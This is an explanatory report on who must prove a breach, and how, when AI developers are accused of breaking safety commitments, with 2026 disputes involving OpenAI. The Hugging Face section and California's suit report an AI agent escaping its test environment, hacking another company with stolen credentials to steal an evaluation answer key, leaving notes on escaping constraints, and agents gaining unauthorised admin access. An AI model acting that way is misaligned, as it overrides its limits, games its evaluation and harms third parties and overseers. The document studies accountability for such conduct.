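# Burden of proof and access to evidence when AI developers are accused of breaking safety commitments

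## What must be decided when an AI developer is accused of breaking a safety commitment?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents explaining how they will check those models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. The titles vary, but the general term is *safety framework*. A typical framework covers a few kinds of catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. For each danger, it sets the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious and describes how to test whether a model has reached that level. It also contains promises about the developer's conduct, such as finishing certain tests before a release, keeping certain safeguards switched on, protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or delaying a release until a named committee approves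 it.

Outsiders can read a developer's safety commitment but can rarely observe whether the developer keeps it. The evidence of whether a test ran, when it ended, what score the model got and who approved the release is in the developer's own files. A person who suspects a breach therefore tends to have few documents, while the company has plenty and a good reason to withhold them. The *adjudicator*, who must still decide the dispute, may be a court, an arbitral tribunal, a regulator or a panel of experts. The *claimant*, the party that alleges breach, may be a public authority, a business partner or a watchdog group.

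### How a promise becomes enforceable

A framework on a company's website is, by itself, close to a statement of intent. California made following it a legal duty through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. According to *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write and publish a framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding. A large developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue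 above $500 million in the previous year. A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

The million-dollar penalty is small, at less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the duty covers. According to FPF, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The total penalty under SB 53 could depend heavily on how a court counts violations, because the law does not define a violation. Releasing an untested model might count as one violation, one per skipped test, or one per day the model stayed available.

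New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that deal with safety frameworks, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept commitments on testing, security and incident reporting. The European Commission was due to start enforcing these in August 2026. Older, more general statutes can also apply to a broken promise. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's experimental AI agents, the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair competition and public nuisance law. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*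 (2026).

A developer can also make a safety commitment in a contract, for example with a government buyer or a large customer. The other party can then bring a claim itself, before a court or an arbitrator. The contract can also specify what a statute may leave open, such as which records the developer must hand over in a dispute. But people outside the contract usually cannot enforce it, even if they are the ones a dangerous model would hurt.

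A developer could also make a bonded commitment. It deposits or pledges a sum, the *bond*, against a stated promise, and loses some or all of it (the *forfeiture*) if an adjudicator finds a breach. Construction and mining companies have long given guarantees of this sort. Bonds for AI safety commitments are a proposal, and SB 53 does not require them. Their advantage is that the parties can agree in advance on a sum large enough for a company with billions in revenue to notice, and can let someone other than the Attorney General bring the claim.

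Larger stakes also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose a developer has posted a $100 million bond. If the adjudicator finds a breach when the developer complied (a *wrongful forfeiture*), the developer could lose the whole sum, and its competitors will be more reluctant to post bonds. If the adjudicator finds no breach when there was one (a *missed breach*), the developer gets its money back and a ruling that appears to show it kept its commitment.

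### Four questions, and who holds the answers

A finding of breach bundles together four decisions, and they call for different records.

| Question | Records that would help answer it | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the commitment say? | Each dated version of the framework, any redacted passages, the terms of a contract or bond | The public has the published text; the developer has the redacted passages; the parties have the contract or bond |
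| What did the developer do? | Evaluation runs, training logs, safeguard settings, deployment approvals, incident tickets | The developer; outside evaluators and cloud providers may have fragments |
| Did that fall short of the commitment? | Test specifications, internal guidance on applying the framework, files on earlier releases, evaluators' reports | Mostly the developer; evaluators have their own reports |
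| What does the developer owe? | Messages showing who knew what and when, usage figures, accounts, evidence of harm | The developer, and anyone the model harmed |

It can be hard to establish what a developer promised, even when its framework is public. SB 53 lets a developer black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must keep the full text for five years and, where it safely can, describe what it removed and why. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The published version may therefore be out of date for up to a month, and a developer accused of skipping a test might answer that it had already dropped the promise. Ordinary words also need defining. Under the Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the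 main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If a framework borrows this definition, a promise to test "before deployment" would allow months of untested use inside the company.

Outsiders are least able to establish what the developer did. An evaluation run is the saved record of a model taking a test, including the tasks, answers, scores and times. Training logs show when the developer changed the model, and so whether it released the same version it tested. Safeguard settings show which filters and monitors were active on a given day. Deployment approvals record who signed off and what evidence they had. Incident tickets are the notes engineers open when something goes wrong.

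SB 53 requires large developers to disclose only a small part of this material. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the public cannot obtain those summaries through a records request. Reports of serious incidents go to the same office. The runs, logs, settings and approvals stay with the developer, and the Act does not require the developer to preserve them, apart from the five-year rule for redacted text.

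The European Code gives more parties access to the evidence, because developers are generally expected to bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models. Kodama and Chen list what those evaluators may need: the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, a version with minimal safeguards, documentation of the training data, and earlier test results. The recommended minimum is 20 business days of access before release. If an evaluator keeps its own files from the evaluation, the developer cannot later lose or edit them.

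Outsiders can easily check a few promises because keeping them is a public act. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Anyone can look for a published assessment, but people outside the company can't check in the same way whether it ran a test.

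Even with complete records, the adjudicator has to judge whether the conduct fell short of the commitment. For example, a developer might run the promised test but have 12 of its 400 tasks crash, or test the model and then train it for another week. The test's specification may settle whether this is a breach. If it doesn't, the developer's earlier releases can help. A developer that reran crashed tasks every other time will struggle to justify not rerunning them now. Some frameworks may be too loose for specifications or past practice to help. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, and a vague enough description is compatible with almost any conduct.

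Deciding how much the developer owes requires further facts. A skipped test might justify a small penalty if an engineer misread a calendar, and a large one if executives expected the model to fail it. Evidence of what they knew is in the company's messages and approvals. Evidence of harm is often elsewhere, such as in the server logs of a business that the model attacked.

### What it takes to prove a breach

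The law of evidence has terms for disputes in which the facts are uncertain, and a small example can introduce them. A developer promises to finish a named 400-task test of hacking ability before it releases a model. It releases the model on June 1, and a claimant alleges that the test was unfinished when it did.

The claimant must first meet the *burden of production*, which means putting forward enough evidence for the adjudicator to consider the issue. A bare statement of doubt is not enough, but a former contractor's screenshot, dated May 31 and showing 310 tasks complete, probably is. The developer might reply with a statement from a manager who recalls that the team ran the other 90 tasks overnight.

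If the adjudicator is still unsure after considering all the evidence, the party with the *burden of persuasion* loses. The *standard of proof* is how probable a fact must be before the adjudicator treats it as established. American civil courts mostly use the "preponderance of the evidence," which means more likely than not, or a probability above 0.5. For some questions they require "clear and convincing" evidence, which has no official number but is well above that. So an adjudicator who puts the probability that a promised test was left unfinished at 0.6 should find a breach under the preponderance standard but not under the stricter one.

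Two other devices help a claimant who cannot get the records. A *presumption* is a rule that one proven fact counts as proof of another unless the other side rebuts it. For example, the terms of a bond might require the adjudicator to presume that the test was unfinished if the developer has no completion record dated before the release. The claimant then has to prove only the release date and the absence of the record. An *adverse inference* is a conclusion the adjudicator draws against a party because of how it handled evidence. If the developer refuses to produce an existing run log, the adjudicator may conclude that the log would have hurt the developer's case, since a company with proof of completion would normally be glad to show it. The adjudicator may conclude the same if the developer deleted the log when it had a duty to keep it, which lawyers call *spoliation*. The inference from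 a refusal can be wrong, because a log of a hacking test may contain working attacks that even a developer that kept its promise would want to guard.

SB 53's rules on retaliation against employees are an example of how a legislature can divide the burden of proof. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that retaliation was a contributing factor in the developer's action. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The Act has no equivalent for breaches of a framework, so California's ordinary civil rule applies. The Attorney General must prove the breach by a preponderance, largely from records that the developer holds.

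### Trust and verification

SB 53's critics mainly object to that gap. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) accepts that the Act holds companies to their own commitments, but objects that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and ARI expects it to reach only fairly egregious cases. ARI also objects that a company can drop a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. This objection is weaker for past conduct, because an update should not excuse a breach of the version in force at the time, but ARI is right that a developer can drop a commitment this way before its next release.

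ARI opposed SB 53 as a model for federal law and wanted a stronger bill, but the statute's text supports ARI's claim about verification. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors. An analysis by Stanford Law School (2025) shows that the draft of SB 53 still had a section on third-party audits in August 2025, a month before the bill became law, but the enacted version has none. The bill's approach was "very light-touch," according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

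Defenders of the Act answer with the phrase "trust but verify," which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the study Newsom commissioned after his veto. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the argument. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. Because companies have much of the relevant expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies get the power to verify their claims. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to produce evidence that legislators can use to write better laws.

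The Carnegie paper says that California will still need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also discloses that three contributors have changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 study and helped write this paper, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' filings.

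SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but it gives neither of them the right to inspect a laboratory, demand evaluation runs or order an audit. To verify a developer's claims, the state has to rely on its general powers of investigation. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had used those powers to demand records from the company. In its November complaint, the department alleged that OpenAI had so far answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

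## What evidence was available when breaches were alleged in 2026?

Between February and November 2026, OpenAI faced three sets of accusations that it had fallen short of its safety promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, based two of them on published documents. The third followed the cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents and involved the attorneys general of 16 states, who can demand records that a watchdog group cannot.

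### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" rating

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for writing software, along with a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework for releases, which it had not done for any earlier model (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). A High model might, for example, be able to run a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help.

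OpenAI based the rating on three hacking tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's threshold on all of them. In one test, the model has to attack a simulated network from start to finish. It succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI did not think these results proved the model had High capability, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defenses of a hardened target. It applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that level of capability.

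The rating mattered because the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. These are all forms of *misalignment*, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

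On that reading, a claimant has to prove only that the model was High and that the safeguards were missing. Outsiders could get most of this from the system card. OpenAI had assigned the High rating itself. It also said that an automated system reviewed the activity of the models its own staff used, but only afterwards. Claimants rarely get anything this close to an admission without a subpoena, but OpenAI acknowledged that this review could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

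OpenAI answered that the framework had not required the safeguards. It wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. The company told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the documents were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

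On the Midas Project's reading of the wording, the public documents are nearly enough to prove a breach. OpenAI's reading adds a condition, so a claimant would also have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could work on its own for long periods, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence on that. OpenAI said it had relied on proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy, and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders cannot read the group's deliberations or inspect the runs behind the proxy scores.

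The public evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access to the model, saw it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI took the simulated-network results as a sign that the model was better at working autonomously on long tasks. The Midas Project added that the company's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But when the security firm Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of challenges that involved planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of them. When it stopped early in Irregular's other tests, it had often given up or asked for hints against instructions.

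The government's result is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's position, because tens of hours is a long time by most standards. But the center's experts were working with the model, and it is unclear from the system card how much they steered it. The logs from those sessions would help determine this.

Even complete logs might not have been enough. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy or to set a threshold for it. An adjudicator could determine from the logs exactly how long the model ran unaided and still not know whether that counted as "long-range." Disclosure can't fix this, so it is a more serious problem than secrecy.

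OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber ability, so it assumed the model had it. It had no good test of autonomy either, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason to assume the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading. The company could fairly reply that its proxy tests and experts did point to limited autonomy, and that a developer that had to assume its model had every poorly measured ability would need safeguards against almost anything. Still, the note did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the model lacked autonomy, so the company was left to decide for itself.

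Internal records, such as drafts of the framework, guidance to staff and messages from the release review, could show whether anyone at OpenAI had treated autonomy as a condition before February. OpenAI's earlier releases are little help, because no earlier model had been High in cybersecurity. In a contract case, a court might apply the old rule that ambiguous wording counts against the party that drafted it. It is less clear that the rule would apply to a safety framework, which gets its legal force from a statute.

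The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation into the release.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirement that it have such a framework. Forlini reported that the document commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI assigns the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and each tier has its own precautions.

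By mid-September, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 Astra. None of their system cards had a tier or section corresponding to any of the four categories. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

Outsiders can check most of this from the published documents, but the exact wording of the promise also matters. If OpenAI promised to *publish* a tier for each model, it broke the promise when it released a model without publishing one. If it promised only to *assign* a tier, which is how Forlini describes the commitment, it could have done so privately. The lack of tiers in the system cards would then be strong evidence, though not proof, that it had not assigned them, and OpenAI could rebut that evidence with one dated page per model recording the tier. Those pages would not fully clear OpenAI, because SB 53 separately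 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

In its reply, OpenAI repeated that it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its system cards. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices matched particular regulations. On this account, the May document describes existing practice more than it makes new promises. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level.

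That answer is reasonable for cyber risk. Readers can learn most of what a tier would have conveyed from Astra's top rating, although someone would still have to work out which tier's precautions applied. The answer is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. The February system card is consistent with that claim. In it, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and discussed misalignment at some length without rating it.

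A missing tier also makes other breaches harder to judge, because the tier determines which precautions a developer must take. Without a loss-of-control tier for GPT-5.6, outsiders could not tell which precautions OpenAI had to take for that model, or whether it had taken them. In July, a GPT-5.6 model was involved in the year's most serious incident.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

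Outsiders soon learned a good deal about the attack from an OpenAI blog post, Hugging Face's technical timeline of the intrusion, and journalists who had spoken to people familiar with OpenAI's practices. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states based their case on these public sources in an August 3 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

By their account, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The company ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and failed to confirm that the environment was sealed. The agent escaped through a software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answer key for its evaluation. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected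 the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

The attorneys general had much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand, though such evidence would distinguish a company that followed its procedures and was unlucky from one that ignored warnings. They quoted press accounts that an agent had left notes explaining how future versions of itself could escape OpenAI's constraints, that monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with evaluation data. The last claim came from four unnamed people. An adjudicator could not question them or examine the notes.

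In the letter, the attorneys general therefore asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including those on how it discovered the intrusion, its internal reviews, earlier similar incidents, its procedures for safe evaluations, and any complaints or recommendations about safeguards. They warned that failing to preserve the records could lead to sanctions for spoliation. A letter like this doesn't oblige a company to hand anything over, but it makes later deletions much harder to explain as routine. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird, who led the group, accused OpenAI of downplaying the breach and giving a vague public response.

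On August 20, Alabama went from asking OpenAI to preserve evidence to ordering the company to hand it over. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gave OpenAI until September 14 to answer 16 requests, including requests for a detailed description of every safety measure in the test, records of any other unauthorized intrusions by OpenAI's models, and the names of staff who had raised safety concerns about testing. Six of the requests copy the August 3 letter almost word for word, as The Next Web noted in *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

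Alabama's lawyers drafted their subpoena to account for records that might have been changed or lost. It required OpenAI to supply every version of each document, with the dates it was created and last modified. For any document that no longer existed, the company had to identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. The person in charge of the response had to swear that OpenAI had withheld nothing except legally privileged material. The subpoena defined the intrusion by reference to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on August 6 and Hugging Face's report as it stood on August 19, so that later edits to either page could not change what the subpoena covered.

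In August, OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers. It promised to give the resulting technical report to the relevant authorities and to publish its findings. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had rewritten its safety framework after the breach, so anyone who wants to prove that the July test broke a commitment will need the version in force in July.

### California's suit

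California's September subpoena was part of a formal investigation that the state had announced in August, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When the state sued on November 16, it had obtained at least one piece of evidence from OpenAI itself. The California Department of Justice alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

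The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without details of each incident. Eighty escapes onto the open internet would be much more alarming than 80 cases in which an agent strayed from its instructions and a monitor stopped it within seconds. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. It would also help to know how many tests OpenAI ran.

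According to the state, the few dozen redacted messages that OpenAI did hand over were external communications containing only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. Such messages are unlikely to show what OpenAI's engineers and managers told one another about the risks. If the state's account is accurate, investigators had the company's summaries of events but not the logs, approvals and internal messages needed to check them.

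The state makes all of these allegations "based on information and belief," a standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff has reason to believe but has not yet proved. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The company also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would keep sharing information.

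Pusateri's point about the industry has some support. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, noted testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But sharing a weakness with competitors does not excuse a company from a promise it made. The two sides' general descriptions of whether OpenAI cooperated contradict each other, and neither is worth much as evidence. A judge could settle most of this dispute by comparing the state's requests with an index of what OpenAI produced. Pusateri was speaking to a reporter. In court, OpenAI will have to contest the factual allegations or argue that they don't amount to a legal violation, normally within 30 days of being served.

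Neither the caption nor the introduction of the state's complaint mentions SB 53. The caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance law. The closest allegation in the introduction is that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The Act could still enter the case, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes.

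Under the older laws, however, the state can win without establishing what a safety framework required. It would have to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public for the nuisance claim, and that the company's assurances were misleading for a deception claim. A dispute like the one over "in conjunction with" would matter much less to either claim. Attorney General Rob Bonta is also asking for more than the civil penalty that SB 53 provides. Boone reports that he wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct. The state would still need evidence of what OpenAI knew, and the company's February system card is a useful public starting point. In that card, published five months before the intrusion, OpenAI wrote that strong hacking ability could make some risks of internal deployment more likely to materialize, and that its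 monitoring could not yet protect against them adequately.

A private lawsuit filed four days before California's suggests how far claimants can get without investigative powers. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The opening describes incidents including an intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, and its footnotes mostly cite news organizations. The groups could describe what AI agents had done to outsiders because the outsiders, or reporters, had found out. They could also point to reports that several of the companies were investigating hundreds, and then thousands, of similar events. But the opening cites no admission like the one OpenAI allegedly made to the state.

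### Which commitments can outsiders judge?

Outsiders can judge whether a developer kept a commitment if there is evidence outside the developer's own files. A promise to publish something is the easiest to check, so the complaint about risk tiers needed little investigation. But publication proves only that a document exists. If OpenAI had given every model a tier of one after a day of testing, its system cards would have looked complete, and the Midas Project could not have shown from them that the tiers were wrong.

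An attack on another company also leaves evidence outside the developer, in the victim's logs. Hugging Face could reconstruct what happened on its servers whether or not OpenAI helped. Such evidence exists only when an incident affects an outsider who notices it, so it might never have revealed the alleged compromise of OpenAI's internal systems. It is also better at proving harm than at proving that a developer broke a commitment. Developers mostly promise to take precautions, and an accident can happen even when they have taken all of them. A developer can also skip every precaution without causing an accident.

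Outsiders are least able to check promises about internal precautions, such as sealing a test environment or monitoring agents while they work. Some of these promises apply only under certain conditions, as OpenAI said of its misalignment safeguards. Outsiders can at least tell when a promise applies if the condition is a rating that the developer publishes, but even the developer may not know if the condition is an ability it has no agreed way to measure.

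Better drafting of OpenAI's framework could have prevented much of the February dispute. If the framework had named a test of autonomy, set the score at which the safeguards became mandatory, and committed OpenAI to publishing the result before release, The Midas Project could have checked from the published score whether the safeguards were required. Someone would still have needed the evaluation runs to verify that OpenAI had reported the score accurately.

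## Who should have to prove breach, and how strong must the proof be?

If California's suit against OpenAI goes to trial, the state will have to prove its allegations by a preponderance of the evidence, and OpenAI could in principle win without proving anything. This is the usual rule in American civil cases.

Lawyers seldom defend this rule at length. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) reviewed treatises and court opinions and found mostly brief statements that wrongly holding a defendant liable is no worse than wrongly clearing one. The US Supreme Court has also reasoned that society has only a "minimal concern" with who wins a private dispute over money. Neither reason fits a promise about catastrophic risk very well, because a missed breach can endanger people who had no part in the agreement.

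The usual rule sets both who must produce evidence and how sure the adjudicator must be of a breach, but an adjudicator or the drafters of a bond can decide these separately. For example, a court could demand near certainty of a breach and still require the developer to produce the test records.

### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply?

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treated the burden of proof, by which they meant the burden of production, as a way to save money. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and presenting it costs something. The side with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favorable, and the other side never needs to present any. So if the claimant has the burden, someone pays to present evidence only when there was a breach. If the developer has it, someone pays only when the developer complied. The court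 should therefore compare two products:

- the probability of breach × the claimant's cost of proving it
- the probability of compliance × the developer's cost of proving it

The burden of proof should go to the side with the lower expected cost of proving its case, which is the probability that its case is true multiplied by the cost of its evidence. Hay and Spier used this rule to explain why claimants usually bear the burden. Suppose that 90 percent of people comply with the law and that evidence costs the claimant 50 percent more than the defendant. If the defendant's evidence costs 1 unit, the claimant's expected cost is 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.15, and the defendant's is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. The claimant should therefore bear the burden unless the court has already seen a sign of wrongdoing that is at least six times as likely after a violation as after compliance.

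In disputes with AI developers, the gap in costs could be much larger than 50 percent. A developer might spend $10,000 to retrieve a dated completion record and have an engineer swear to it, while a claimant might spend $500,000 on document requests, experts and arguments over redactions to establish that no such record exists. If developers comply 90 percent of the time, giving the claimant the burden would cost an average of $50,000 per dispute, compared with $9,000 if the developer had it. At that rate of compliance, the burden should move to the developer if the claimant's costs are more than nine times the developer's.

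Courts already place some burdens on the party that can more easily produce the evidence. When the US Internal Revenue Service claims unpaid tax in the Tax Court, the taxpayer generally has to produce the evidence, because the taxpayer has better access to it. A debtor who claims to have paid must show it, since a receipt is easy to produce. A developer that promised to run a named test is in a similar position, because one dated record can show that it kept the promise. But if the developer promised to monitor AI agents adequately for a year, proving that it did so could cost it as much as proving a breach would cost the claimant.

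The model's main weakness here is its assumption that both sides know what the evidence shows. A watchdog that suspects a developer of skipping a test usually doesn't know. If the developer had the burden of proof, the watchdog could file a claim on little more than suspicion. Hay and Spier recognized that a defendant who must pay to prove its innocence will also pay to settle, so claimants may bring claims without merit. An AI developer might be even more willing to settle, because proving its innocence could require showing outsiders the contents of a hacking test. The terms of a bond could reduce this risk by limiting who may bring a claim and making claimants pay for baseless ones.

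In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) analyzed a case closer to this one, in which an arbitrator has to set compensation using only what the two parties choose to submit and can verify. Neither party can verify how much it knows, so the arbitrator can't assume that a silent party is hiding something. Shin worked out how the arbitrator's rule should change with the quality of each party's information. In a dispute over an AI test, Shin's result is a reason to count a lack of evidence more heavily against the developer, because the developer almost certainly knows whether its own test finished and an outsider almost certainly doesn't.

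Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by asking how litigation affects people's behavior before any dispute begins. Sanchirico found that when the question is what one party did, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the *other* party bears the burden. That would leave the burden with the claimant. But a developer has little to fear from a claimant who can't get evidence, so this argument is more persuasive when the claimant has real access to the records, as a customer with a contractual right to inspect them would.

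### How probable should a breach have to be?

Suppose the adjudicator has considered all the evidence and puts the probability of a breach at *p*. Let C_w be the cost of a wrongful forfeiture and C_m the cost of a missed breach. If the adjudicator finds a breach, there is a probability of 1 − p that the finding is wrong, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_w. If the adjudicator finds no breach, the expected cost is p × C_m. Finding a breach is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_w is less than p × C_m, which rearranges to:

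p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

When a missed breach and a wrongful forfeiture are equally harmful, the threshold for proving breach is 50 percent, the preponderance standard. If a missed breach is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. If a wrongful forfeiture is three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 75 percent, which, according to Kaplow, some lawyers loosely associate with "clear and convincing" evidence.

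The required strength of proof depends only on the ratio between the harm from a wrongful forfeiture, C_w, and the harm from a missed breach. A bigger bond may increase both harms, so it does not automatically call for stronger proof. The size of the bond is also a poor measure of C_w, because someone else receives whatever the developer loses. The more lasting harm from a wrongful forfeiture is that developers learn they can keep a promise and still lose the money. The harm from a missed breach includes the danger from the untested model and the lesson to other developers that they can skip tests too.

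An example shows how much the standard of proof can matter. Suppose developers broke their promises in 20 of 100 disputes over skipped tests, and the claimant's evidence is a leaked message in which a manager proposes to skip the end of the test. Suppose also that such messages exist in 60 percent of the cases with a breach and in 20 percent of the others, because teams sometimes drop a bad idea. The evidence then appears in 12 of the 20 cases with a breach and 16 of the 80 without one. Although it is three times as likely if there was a breach, only 12 of the 28 developers with such a message, or about 43 percent, broke their promise.

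The claimant would lose all 28 cases under a 50 percent standard and win them all under a 25 percent standard. The lower standard would produce 16 wrongful forfeitures, and the higher one would miss 12 breaches. If a missed breach is three times as bad as a wrongful forfeiture, those 12 are as bad as 36 wrongful forfeitures, so the lower standard is better. But more than half of the developers that lost their bonds under it would be ones that had kept their word, and companies will notice that when deciding whether to post a bond.

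The table shows how strong the evidence must be to meet different standards of proof if the adjudicator starts from a 20 percent probability of breach, as in the example.

| Standard of proof | Relative costs that justify it | How many times likelier the evidence must be under breach than under compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | A missed breach costs 3 times as much | More than 1.3 |
| 50% | Both errors cost the same | More than 4 |
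| 75% | A wrongful forfeiture costs 3 times as much | More than 12 |
| 90% | A wrongful forfeiture costs 9 times as much | More than 36 |

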